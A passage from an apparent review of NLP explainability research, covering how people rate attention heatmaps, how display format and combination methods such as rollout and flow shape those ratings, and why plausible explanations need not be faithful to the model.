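The researchers tested both remedies in the experiment with integrated gradients. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. With bars, word length no longer had a detectable effect, which is good evidence that longer words get higher ratings because their coloured areas are larger. But the bars did not remove the effect of rank within the sentence, even though their fixed top and bottom should have made it easier to judge each word on its own.

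The case for the corrected colours is weaker. Schuff and colleagues credit them with removing the change in ratings over the session, but in this experiment ratings of the ordinary heatmap did not change significantly over the session (*p* = 0.26). Word length still affected ratings of the corrected heatmaps. Sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation also affected them, although these three had no significant effect on ratings of the ordinary heatmaps. The procedure may have overcorrected, since it adjusted the colours to offset distortions measured with different people and sentences.

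Both remedies, bars and corrected colours, also shifted ratings overall. Bars lowered the score on the underlying scale by 0.60, and corrected colours raised it by 1.11. Neighbouring ratings were about 1.6 apart on that scale on average, so the shifts were roughly 0.4 of a rating step down and 0.7 of a step up. If one study displayed its weights as bars and another as corrected colours, their average ratings could differ by about a point even if nothing else differed.

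### Medical experts and four displays

People do not necessarily like a display that they read more accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested several displays of real attention weights on a realistic task. Five medical experts from different specialties each classified 200 abstracts by type of study, such as a systematic review or a randomised controlled trial. They worked in Epistemonikos, a platform physicians use to find medical evidence, with a browser extension that added the model's prediction and the highlights.

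The model was XLNet, a transformer that the researchers had trained further on 399,737 documents from the platform. On 18,854 test documents, its average F1 was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for BERT and 0.84 for BioBERT, two other transformers. The researchers took the attention weights from the last layer and averaged them over its heads to get one number per word. They compared four displays:

- plain text, without any attention weights;
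- background colour, which was darker behind words with larger weights;
- text brightness, with darker letters for larger weights;
- a horizontal bar under each word, with a length proportional to the weight.

After each abstract, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the model's probability for its prediction were for classifying it. The next table shows the average ratings for the highlighted words, as reported in the paper's text. A dash means the paper's text gives no average for that combination.

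| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised controlled trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The experts did not find the highlights very helpful in any display, with the highest averages around 3. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4 for every type of article, and that rating did not differ significantly between displays. The two ratings may be related, because when a model is nearly always right and its confidence is shown, an expert may have little left to learn from the highlighted words. The same highlights might seem more helpful with a less accurate model, or in a task where the expert has to decide whether to overrule the model.

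Bars got the lowest ratings for every type of article in the table, by 0.4 to 0.83 points. Carvallo and colleagues expected the opposite, because a principle of visualisation design favours bars on the grounds that people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. But an expert who wants to find the relevant sentence quickly doesn't need to know that one weight is 1.3 times another. Shading draws the eye to the right place, while a row of bars under every line of an abstract may make the text harder to read.

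In the second phase, the experts could choose a display or turn the highlights off, but the paper gives no figures on their choices. It does report results from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Lower scores are better except for performance, where the paper treats higher scores as better.

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
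|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

The experts gave background colour the lowest scores for mental demand, time pressure and effort, but they were least frustrated with plain text and rated their own performance highest with it. The researchers think this is because the experts already knew the platform without highlights.

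These differences are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Mental demand scores with background colour had a standard deviation of 26.8. If each expert answered the questionnaire once per display, the standard error of their mean is about 12 points, more than the 8.9-point difference from plain text. The paper reports no significance tests for workload.

The small number of experts also limits the helpfulness ratings, even though there are 1,000 annotated abstracts. Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, so 200 of them carry less information than ratings from 200 people. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent ratings is

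$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of ratings, *m* is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same person. With 1,000 ratings, 200 per person and a modest ρ of 0.2, the result is about 25. Comparing displays within each expert removes differences in how generously experts rate overall, but one expert who strongly dislikes bars could still account for much of the gap. Carvallo and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance of article type and display, and don't mention a term for the individual expert. In the experiments with coloured sentences, participants differed strongly both in how high their ratings were overall and in how much they reacted to colour.

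### Liking a display and reading it correctly

Other ways of displaying attention have problems too. *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) notes that text of varying size is often hard to read and that colours can be a problem for colour-blind people. *An empirical user-study of text-based nonverbal annotation systems for human-human conversations* (2021) tested conversation transcripts in which words with more attention had larger, darker letters. The 104 participants guessed the speaker's emotion correctly 65.7% of the time with this formatting and 67.3% without it, and found the formatted transcripts less usable. Some mistakenly associated large letters with a loud voice.

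Ramírez, Baez and Casati found in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* that highlighting reduced the effort of classifying texts but did not improve accuracy, and that poor highlighting could reduce accuracy. A worker who rates highlights as helpful may therefore mean that they saved time.

People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to what they have understood. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) cites a study in which lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but often misinterpreted them. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that the better people understood visual explanations of biased models, the less they trusted those models. However, format does not always affect trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), overall trust rose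 significantly whether the explanations from a system for optimisation tasks used pictures, rules or ordinary language.

Bars removed the effect of word length in one study but got the lowest helpfulness ratings in another. The two studies used different people, texts, questions and types of bar, so they don't prove that people like the more accurate display less. But a researcher who chooses the attention map display with the best ratings can't be sure that people read it correctly.

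### What a rating study has to control

To attribute a difference in ratings to the weights, a researcher needs two heatmaps that differ only in where the weights are. Shuffling the weights among the words comes close to this, because the set of weights stays the same, and so do the range of colours and the number of strongly coloured words. Maps from two different models may also differ in style. One may colour a few words darkly while the other colours the whole text faintly, and raters may prefer one style regardless of which words are coloured.

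Shuffling attention weights changes the amount of colour in a heatmap as well as the relevance of the coloured words. If the original map colours "disappointing" and the shuffled one colours "of", the shuffled map has less red. Researchers could control for this by exchanging weights only between words of similar length, or by including word length in the statistical analysis. The comparison by Mohankumar and colleagues has the same problem, because their new network moved attention from punctuation to longer words such as adjectives. Some people may have voted for its heatmaps because the shading was easier to see.

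The text, the display and the model's output should also be the same for both maps. Shuffling often changed the output in the question-answering study by Vashishth and colleagues. Raters should see the maps in random order, because if ratings rise over the session, showing all the original maps first could give the shuffled ones an advantage. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presented three alternative written explanations for each claim in a new random order.

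When the same people rate many maps, the analysis also has to account for differences between the raters. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) does this with a mixed-effects model for explanations of tabular data. Having each person rate more maps cannot make up for having very few people.

Comparing a heatmap with plain text does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of highlighting, because plain text lacks both. The experts in the study by Carvallo and colleagues never saw shuffled weights, so their low ratings could mean that the attention weights were poor, that any highlighting was of little use next to an accurate prediction, or both. If they had rated shuffled highlights as highly as the original ones, the position of the weights could not have contributed much to their ratings. *Evaluating Saliency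 Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) avoids this problem by including words with random scores among the explanations it tests.

These distortions matter most when the difference between two maps is small. Word length and presentation order are unlikely to explain the 72-point fall in approval of the film-review maps after shuffling, especially since annotators did not judge exact shades. But distortions could explain a half-point difference on a five-point scale, because a change of display alone produced gaps of that size in the medical experts' ratings.

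## Do the findings hold for transformer language models?

The findings hold only in part. Shuffling attention weights did little harm to most recurrent networks that read a single text, but it clearly harmed a transformer. In a 2026 study of large language models, explanations became less faithful by one measure but still matched people's markings about as well as before. Those explanations were not attention maps, however. No study appears to have both asked people to rate attention maps from a current language model and tested whether the weights behind those maps affected the output.

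### Which map should a person judge?

The recurrent classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one set of attention weights per text, but a transformer has one for each token (a word or a piece of one) in every head. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 122 tokens produces 144 × 122 = 17,568 sets of weights. That is too many for people to rate, so researchers have to choose among them or combine them before collecting ratings.

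Whether a rater accepts an attention map can depend on which layer it comes from. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, describe a German-to-English transformer that has just received the word "a" and is about to produce "student". Its earlier layers attend mainly to "ein" ("a"), and its later layers to "Schüler" ("student"). A bilingual rater who expects the shaded word to match the next English word would accept the later map and reject the earlier one, although both may accurately show which words their layer drew on.

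Layers also differ in how concentrated their weights are. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer in which the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. By then each position contained information from the others, so it mattered less which one a head attended to. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found the opposite trend in OPT-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers. The average entropy of its weights was equivalent to an even split over about 50 tokens in the first layer and about two in layer 23.

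Much of the attention weight also falls on tokens with little content. BERT inserts one marker at the start of the text, whose final vector goes to the classifier, and another where a passage ends. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that both markers, along with full stops and commas, get very large weights. In many language models, a large share of the attention goes to the first few tokens regardless of their meaning. A rater would probably find a raw attention map from a head with this pattern senseless.

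### Four ways to make one map out of many

The simplest way is to average. If $W^{(l,h)}$ is the table of weights for head *h* in layer *l*, with one row per reading token, the average over the *H* heads is

$$W^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} W^{(l,h)}$$

Researchers can then show the average for the last layer, as in the XLNet study with medical experts, or average across the layers too. In both cases, they treat the weight on a position as the weight on the input word at that position.

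Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed, traces the weights back to the input words. A transformer layer adds the result of its attention to the vector already at each position. Rollout represents this by mixing the weights half and half with the identity matrix *I*, in which each position keeps only its own vector. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(l)} = A^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$$

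Attention flow, from the same paper, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from a position in the last layer back to each word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. With two layers, the flow from position *s* to word *t* is

$$F_{st} = \sum_k \min\!\left(A^{(2)}_{sk},\, A^{(1)}_{kt}\right)$$

With more layers, routes can share a pipe, and an algorithm has to find the maximum.

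Kobayashi and colleagues change what is measured within a layer. A head does not add up the input vectors themselves but transformed versions of them, $f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$, where the *W*s and *b* are learned. They therefore multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Suppose a two-layer transformer reads "plot was terrible" after a start marker, and the classifier uses the marker's final vector. In both layers, the marker gives weights of 0.2 to "plot", 0.5 to "was" and 0.3 to "terrible". In the first layer, each of the three words gives 0.8 to "terrible" and 0.1 each to "plot" and "was". Averaging the marker's weights over the two layers doesn't change them, so "was" ranks highest.

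Rollout also counts what "was" had read in the first layer. After the half-and-half mixing, the marker's second-layer weights are 0.5 on itself, 0.10 on "plot", 0.25 on "was" and 0.15 on "terrible". In the first layer, the same four positions have mixed weights of 0.15, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90 on "terrible". The rollout score of "terrible" is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.90 = 0.35$$

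The score of "was" is 0.275, so "terrible" now comes first. For the last method, suppose the transformed vectors of "plot", "was" and "terrible" in the second layer have lengths 2, 0.5 and 3. The table rescales the scores so that each column sums to 1, apart from rounding.

| Word | Averaging | Rollout | Flow | Weight × vector length, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
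| was | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| terrible | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A rater would probably reject the averaged map and accept the rollout map, although both come from the same model and prediction. Ratings of a transformer's attention therefore depend partly on the method used to combine the weights.

### How well do combined maps track the model?

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on predicting whether the next verb should be singular or plural, a task with a clear right answer. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each map with two importance scores. One score was the change in the probability of the correct answer when they replaced a word with an unknown-word token, and the other was a gradient. They also compared the maps with gradients for DistilBERT on 100 film-review sentences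 from SST-2.

| Map from the last layer | Verb number: replacing words | Verb number: gradients | Film reviews: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, rollout and flow did much better than the last layer's raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69 on the replacement test, so most of the gain could be had without tracing. On film reviews, all three maps were nearly unrelated to the gradients. Rollout and flow therefore correct for the mixing of positions, but they do not make the map a reliable guide to a realistic classifier.

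In one of the model's mistaken predictions, rollout and flow gave high scores to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Making that noun singular reversed the model's decision, so the noun had apparently misled it. A rater would correctly call the noun irrelevant to the verb, and might therefore reject a useful map.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema never compared their maps with a reference from outside the model. That is true, but such a reference, for example words that people had marked, would have tested plausibility. Scores that come from the model are the appropriate comparison for faithfulness, despite their weaknesses. The paper also introduces a map for a chosen label, which combines relevance scores for each head with gradients and removes negative contributions. The four methods above give the same map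 for every label.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the markers, full stops and commas contributed little despite their large weights, because their transformed vectors were short. For the separating marker, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. They take this as support for Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a head puts its weight on this marker when there is no useful information to collect. A rater who dislikes a BERT heatmap because it shades punctuation would then be right that the shading is misleading. In Mohankumar and colleagues' recurrent networks, by contrast, the punctuation may have carried a summary of the context.

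However, a long vector is not necessarily influential. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a vector may point in a direction that later layers do not use.

Most current language models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout and flow towards the start of the text. Suppose a two-layer decoder processes three words, and each position divides its attention evenly among the words available to it. From the last position, rollout gives the first word 0.32 and the second 0.24, although every position with access to both words weights them equally. Flow is also hard to use on long texts because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. A text ten times as long takes about 10,000 times as long to process.

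### Shuffling attention inside BERT

Vashishth and colleagues repeated their shuffling experiment on BERT, which they had trained further on single-text and two-text tasks, and on a translation transformer. They shuffled the weights in one layer, then two, and so on. Performance fell substantially on all three tasks, including the single-text one. In translation, shuffling did the most harm at the decoder's first step and in the attention between the encoder and decoder, where it almost stopped information from the source sentence reaching the translation.

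"Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" explains its results for recurrent models by arguing that attention over a single text is only a gate. According to the paper, this does not apply to BERT, because BERT computes each token's weights with respect to another token, even when there is only one text. The number of input texts is therefore not enough to determine whether attention matters. The rule that attention hardly matters for single texts covers, at most, models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder.

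But the shuffle disrupted more of the model in BERT than in the recurrent models, where it changed only the last weighted sum. In BERT, attention is part of the encoder and is the only way for information to move between positions, so the start marker contains nothing about the review until attention brings it there. Shuffling an early layer therefore corrupts the vectors that all the later layers receive. A closer equivalent of the recurrent test would shuffle only the start marker's weights in the last layer.

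The loss of accuracy also does not show that any displayed map is faithful. It is a result about the whole set of weights and would be the same whether a researcher displayed the last layer's average, a rollout map or a single head. Those maps can rank the words differently, as they did with "was" and "terrible" in the example, so they cannot all correctly show which word mattered most. Researchers also cannot shuffle a rollout map directly, because its scores are calculated afterwards and the model never uses them.

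Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem in a transformer than in a model with one attention layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation's importance scores must predict the effects of changes to the model or its input, and training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind. An ordinary BERT is not trained on shuffled attention, so the shuffling test fails the second condition. Small disturbances can also build up from layer to layer. If each of 12 shuffled layers preserved 95% of the useful information, only 54% would remain at the end. The second condition is strict, since it would rule out most tests on models that are already trained, but it is a good reason not to treat a large loss in performance as proof that each layer's weights were important.

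*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work by other researchers who removed heads instead of shuffling weights. Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues found that heads that put large weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words were essential despite lower average weights.

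These results are compatible with the damage from shuffling whole layers. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. A rater could therefore see a sensible attention map from a head whose removal would change little. Removing a head can also give the layers above it unfamiliar inputs, so some researchers replace its output with the average over a dataset to reduce this risk.

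### Adding attention in larger models

Dangal and Shakya tested whether more attention to certain tokens would change what decoders predict. Their hypothesis was that function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, relay context from earlier in the text. They added a constant to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads:

$$\alpha'_{qj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(e_{qj} + B_j)$$

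Here $e_{qj}$ is the ordinary score of token *j* for reading position *q*, and $B_j$ is a constant for function words and punctuation and 0 for all other tokens. With the largest constant, 2, average attention to function words and punctuation five tokens away rose by 16% to 24%.

The extra attention did not reliably improve predictions in GPT-2 or the LLaMA-3.2 model with about one billion parameters. In OPT-1.3B, it improved them by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but made them worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. In the three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, it made predictions worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs. The researchers conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and does not control it.

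That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. A constant of 2 multiplies each favoured token's weight relative to any other token by about 7.4, so a rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. They also confirmed it only at the short distance. If function words have short transformed vectors in these models, as frequent words do in BERT, extra weight on them would add little, even if the weights on other words were important.

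Dangal and Shakya offer a second result in support. For each model, they measured how fast attention declines with distance and how often the model could pick out the right name from four similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say the attention measurements would predict the opposite, but compared with a distance of five tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less also did better. Comparing two models with different designs proves little either way. Both models became more successful as the distance grew, which does count against a simple link between attention and success, although the facts also stood further apart in those trials.

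### Removing whole attention layers

A June 2026 study, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, comes closest to measuring plausibility and faithfulness together in large language models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with four to eight billion parameters (Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 and two sizes of Qwen-3). They started with the layers that changed their input least, which were mostly later ones. Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06. An attention map from one of the last layers may therefore come from a layer the model can do without.

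However, the researchers scored the words with LIME and Kernel SHAP and did not evaluate attention maps. They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency on 200 texts from each of eight datasets, which covered question answering, sentiment and inference. The table gives three of their results for LIME. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about passages, and TweetEval contains tweets labelled by sentiment.

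| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, BoolQ | 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| | 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TweetEval | 0 | 0.656 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| | 12 | 0.636 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3, TweetEval | 0 | 0.520 | 0.016 | 0.166 |
| | 8 | 0.624 | 0.217 | 0.191 |

In the first two cases, accuracy hardly changed, but removing the top-ranked words reduced the pruned model's confidence much less than the original's. In the third case, comprehensiveness, which measures this reduction, rose. By the researchers' count, pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method, but in only 8 of 16 for Llama-3.

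The description "less faithful" is based mainly on a fall in comprehensiveness. Sufficiency also tended to fall, which counts as an improvement. The researchers point out that pruning can reduce the model's confidence in general, which lowers both scores, so part of the change may reflect lower confidence rather than the quality of the explanations.

To measure plausibility, four annotators marked the parts of each text that were relevant to the task. Each annotator marked eight texts per dataset, three that all four marked and five that no one else did, which made 23 different texts per dataset. The overlap between these markings and the explanations stayed broadly stable as layers were removed, with a small decline that was clearest for the top 10% of words. The researchers conclude that an explanation can remain plausible while becoming less faithful.

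This result agrees in direction with the rest of the literature, but the human evidence is limited. With 23 texts, a moderate fall in overlap could easily go unnoticed. The annotators also disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters, was 0.66 for one set of science questions, 0.29 for BoolQ and between 0.33 and 0.41 for the other six datasets, based on only three shared texts per dataset. When annotators agree this little, even a perfect explanation could not match all of them, and an overlap score that starts low has less room to fall. The annotators never saw the explanations, so nobody judged whether the explanations were convincing.

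### Who has asked people about current models?

The closest recent study in which people rated attention maps used images. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five experienced clinicians looked at 20 medical images, each with a question and two attention maps from the same model, one from before and one from after a correction called VGRefine. Without knowing which was which, they chose the map that seemed more clinically reasonable and trustworthy. They described the corrected maps as less noisy and closer to where a clinician would look. The study tested clinicians' preferences carefully, but it did not test whether the maps faithfully showed what influenced the model's answers.

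*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that a language model writes itself. The researchers prompted the model to mark the supporting facts in the question and in its answer. People who saw these highlights checked answers about 15 seconds faster. They recognized 84% of the correct answers as correct but only 55% of the wrong ones as wrong, and the researchers report that highlights tend to make users believe an answer is right. The model generates these highlights as text, and they have no fixed relation to its attention weights.

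The gap may exist partly because researchers now seldom explain chatbots with attention maps. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey explanation methods for language models and warn that the size and design of transformers make it harder to tell convincing explanations from faithful ones. They list attention-based methods for BERT and for encoder-decoder models, but the eight methods they list for decoder-only models such as GPT-4 rely instead on word-importance scores, prompting, written reasoning steps or direct changes to the model's internal components.

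## What can a human rating show about the quality of an explanation?

A human rating can show that people accept the highlighted words as a reason for the output, but not that the model used those words. Some researchers therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Others reply that explanations are for people, so they should be judged by how people respond to them. Researchers can also ask people to predict what the model will do, then check those predictions against the model's output. In text tasks, explanations have often failed to improve these predictions.

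### Why raters cannot check faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers shouldn't test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. Raters don't know how the model reached its output, and if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, researchers can't ask annotators for the model's true reasons and score explanations against those. They also object to tests that rely on the correct label of each text, because such tests bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.

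They don't show what raters go by instead, but it is most likely their own reading of the text. Mohseni and Ragan expected this, and some workers' comments in the colour experiments by Schuff and colleagues suggest it.

The argument covers only raters who know nothing about the model beyond what they see. One of the classifiers Nguyen used was a logistic regression, which is simple enough for a researcher to calculate each word's exact contribution. Anyone could check a list of highlighted words against that calculation, but the calculation alone would show whether the list was accurate, and the person's opinion of the words would add nothing.

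### A model that is right for a bad reason

The argument is easiest to test on a model that gets the right answer from the wrong evidence. Suppose the negative reviews in a classifier's training data mention the plot far more often than the positive ones, and the classifier has learned to rely on the word "plot". It correctly labels "plot was terrible" negative. Its attention weights are 0.665 on "plot", 0.090 on "was" and 0.245 on "terrible", and only the hidden state of "plot" contributes to the score. A heatmap of these weights accurately shows "plot" as the most important word. Now suppose someone swaps the shading of "plot" and "terrible" in the heatmap without changing the model. Most raters would prefer the second heatmap, although it misidentifies the word the model relied on.

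A team that chose its explanation method by such ratings would choose the one that does not show the classifier's fault. The classifier would probably also label "plot was wonderful" as negative, and only the map that people disliked indicated this.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) studied 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half written by crowd workers who had only imagined their stays. A linear classifier told the two apart with 86.3% accuracy. In one deceptive review that it classified correctly, the highlighted evidence included the word "Chicago". This highlight looks absurd to a newcomer, but it is faithful, because a linear classifier adds up fixed word scores and the highlights show the largest of them. Lai and colleagues attribute the word's score to a tendency of people who imagine a stay to name the city, while real guests mention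 specific places.

A rater who rejected "Chicago" would therefore have been wrong about the explanation, and partly wrong about the model, because the word was a real clue in this dataset. The rejection could still be useful. If a separate test has shown that a map is faithful, a complaint about the map also applies to the model. For example, a developer who learns that the classifier relies on "plot" can change the training data.

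### What can be said for plausible explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter defend a more permissive idea of explanation and cite Rudin and Riedl in support. They report that Rudin defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of how a decision was made, which need not be faithful. Riedl compares such explanations to the way people account for their past actions, by making up a story that plausibly justifies what they did even if it doesn't accurately describe what happened in their brains.

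The comparison has some merit. If a colleague explains why she rejected an application, others can check her reasons against the application, however she actually reached her decision. Shading the word "terrible" likewise points a reader to good evidence for the label, which may be enough for someone who wants to check the label quickly. But the word would be equally good evidence if the classifier had picked the label at random, so the shading justifies the label without explaining how the model arrived at it.

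Wiegreffe and Pinter do not claim that plausibility is enough for every purpose. They say their adversarial results should make people cautious about expecting attention to supply the one true, faithful account. They also report that Rudin considers a real understanding of how inputs relate to outputs more desirable than a plausible story, though harder to achieve.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, go further and treat explaining as communication. They complain that most tests of explanations sidestep "the main practical goal", which is to get an explanation across to a human user. Their framework has a classifier *C*, an explainer *E* and a layperson *L*. The explainer sees the text and the classifier's output and sends a message, which in their experiments is an unordered set of words from the text. The layperson has to work out the output from the message. The score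 is the share of texts for which this succeeds:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\big]$$

CSR is the communication success rate, *N* is the number of texts, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The layperson can be a human or a simple linear classifier. Attention, one of the explainers, did better overall than methods based on gradients or on erasing words.

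Treviso and Martins rightly use this score as a criterion of plausibility, because communication can succeed with a false message. An explainer could send "the" for every positive output and "of" for every negative one, and a layperson who had learned the code would always be right. When Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a layperson together, they guarded against this by banning common function words from the messages and, for most of the training texts, hiding the classifier's output from the explainer.

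The three positions license different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Position | Evidence | What one may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | A test on the model | The output depended on these words |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, after Riedl | Ratings | People accept these words as a reason for the output |
| Treviso and Martins | Guesses from the message | People can recover the output from these words |

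So the positions conflict less than they seem to. The mistake is to collect ratings and then make the claim in the first row.

### Plausible or not, faithful or not

An explanation can be plausible, faithful, both or neither, but faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some inputs, because it simplifies the model. They would like researchers to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. In the table, "faithful" means faithful to a useful degree.

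| Combination | Case | Likely rating | What the rating shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | Attention maps for bAbI stories | High | The words suit the answer. The evidence of influence came from shuffling the weights |
| Plausible, not faithful | Trained attention on MPQA | High | The words suit the label. Their influence remains unknown |
| Faithful, not plausible | "Chicago" in a fake hotel review | Low | Readers don't see the word as a reason. The map may still be accurate |
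| Neither | Randomly highlighted words | Low | Readers don't see the words as reasons. That the map is also false needs a separate test |

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) compares trained and non-trained attention on MPQA, a collection of news articles with annotated opinions, using about 700 human evaluations. People found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the non-trained attention 87.9% of the time. In direct comparisons, they preferred the trained version in 34.7% of cases and the non-trained version in 18.0%, and called the rest a draw. Judged by these ratings alone, the training would seem successful, but the trained weights were a poor guide to the most influential word. Finding that word took 17 probes on average, which was worse than the random baseline.

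Nguyen describes two cases where highlights reflected the model but misled people. In the first, a neural network wrongly labelled a film review positive, partly because of the words "quentin" and "clint", which it associated with praise from the reviews in its training data. Most workers who saw the highlights guessed that the output was negative. In the second, a classifier confidently assigned an e-mail from an atheism newsgroup to a group about Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "proofs", all more common in the Christian group. Deleting a small share of the words changed the prediction, so the highlights were good by that test. Workers read the e-mail, recognised its source and guessed "atheism".

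A high rating can still be some evidence of faithfulness. How much depends on what the alternative is, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

Suppose a map has a 50% chance of being faithful before anyone rates it, and the model usually relies on sensible words, so that raters approve of 90% of its faithful maps. If unfaithful maps shade words at random, raters might approve of 12% of them, as they did with the shuffled film-review maps. An approved map then has an 88% chance of being faithful. But if unfaithful maps also shade sensible words 90% of the time, the chance stays at 50% after approval. If, in addition, the model mostly relies on shortcuts, so that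 only 30% of its faithful maps look sensible, approval lowers the chance from 50% to 25%.

Determining which of these cases applies requires knowing how often the model's real reasons look sensible, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. There is evidence for the less favourable cases. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) found that raters can trust an attention map that omits a factor the model relies on.

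### How far human and automatic scores agree

If human scores closely tracked automatic tests of faithfulness, researchers could use one in place of the other. Nguyen checked this for several explanation methods, though not for attention. One automatic score was the switching point, the share of words that must go, most important first, before the predicted label changes. The other was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is based on the drop in the predicted label's probability:

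$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..k})\big) \Big\rangle$$

Here *f* is the probability of the predicted label, $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ is the text without its *k* top-ranked words, *K* is 10, and the angle brackets mean an average over texts. A higher AOPC means the highlighted words mattered more to the prediction. The human score came from the guessing test, not from ratings of quality. These are the results for a neural network on film reviews.

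| Highlighted words chosen by | AOPC | Words deleted before the label changed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.008 | 68% | 52% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies of the text | 0.213 | 20% | 80% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.243 | 7% | 85% |
| Leaving out one word at a time | 0.244 | 6% | 87% |
| Gradients | 0.244 | 6% | 85% |

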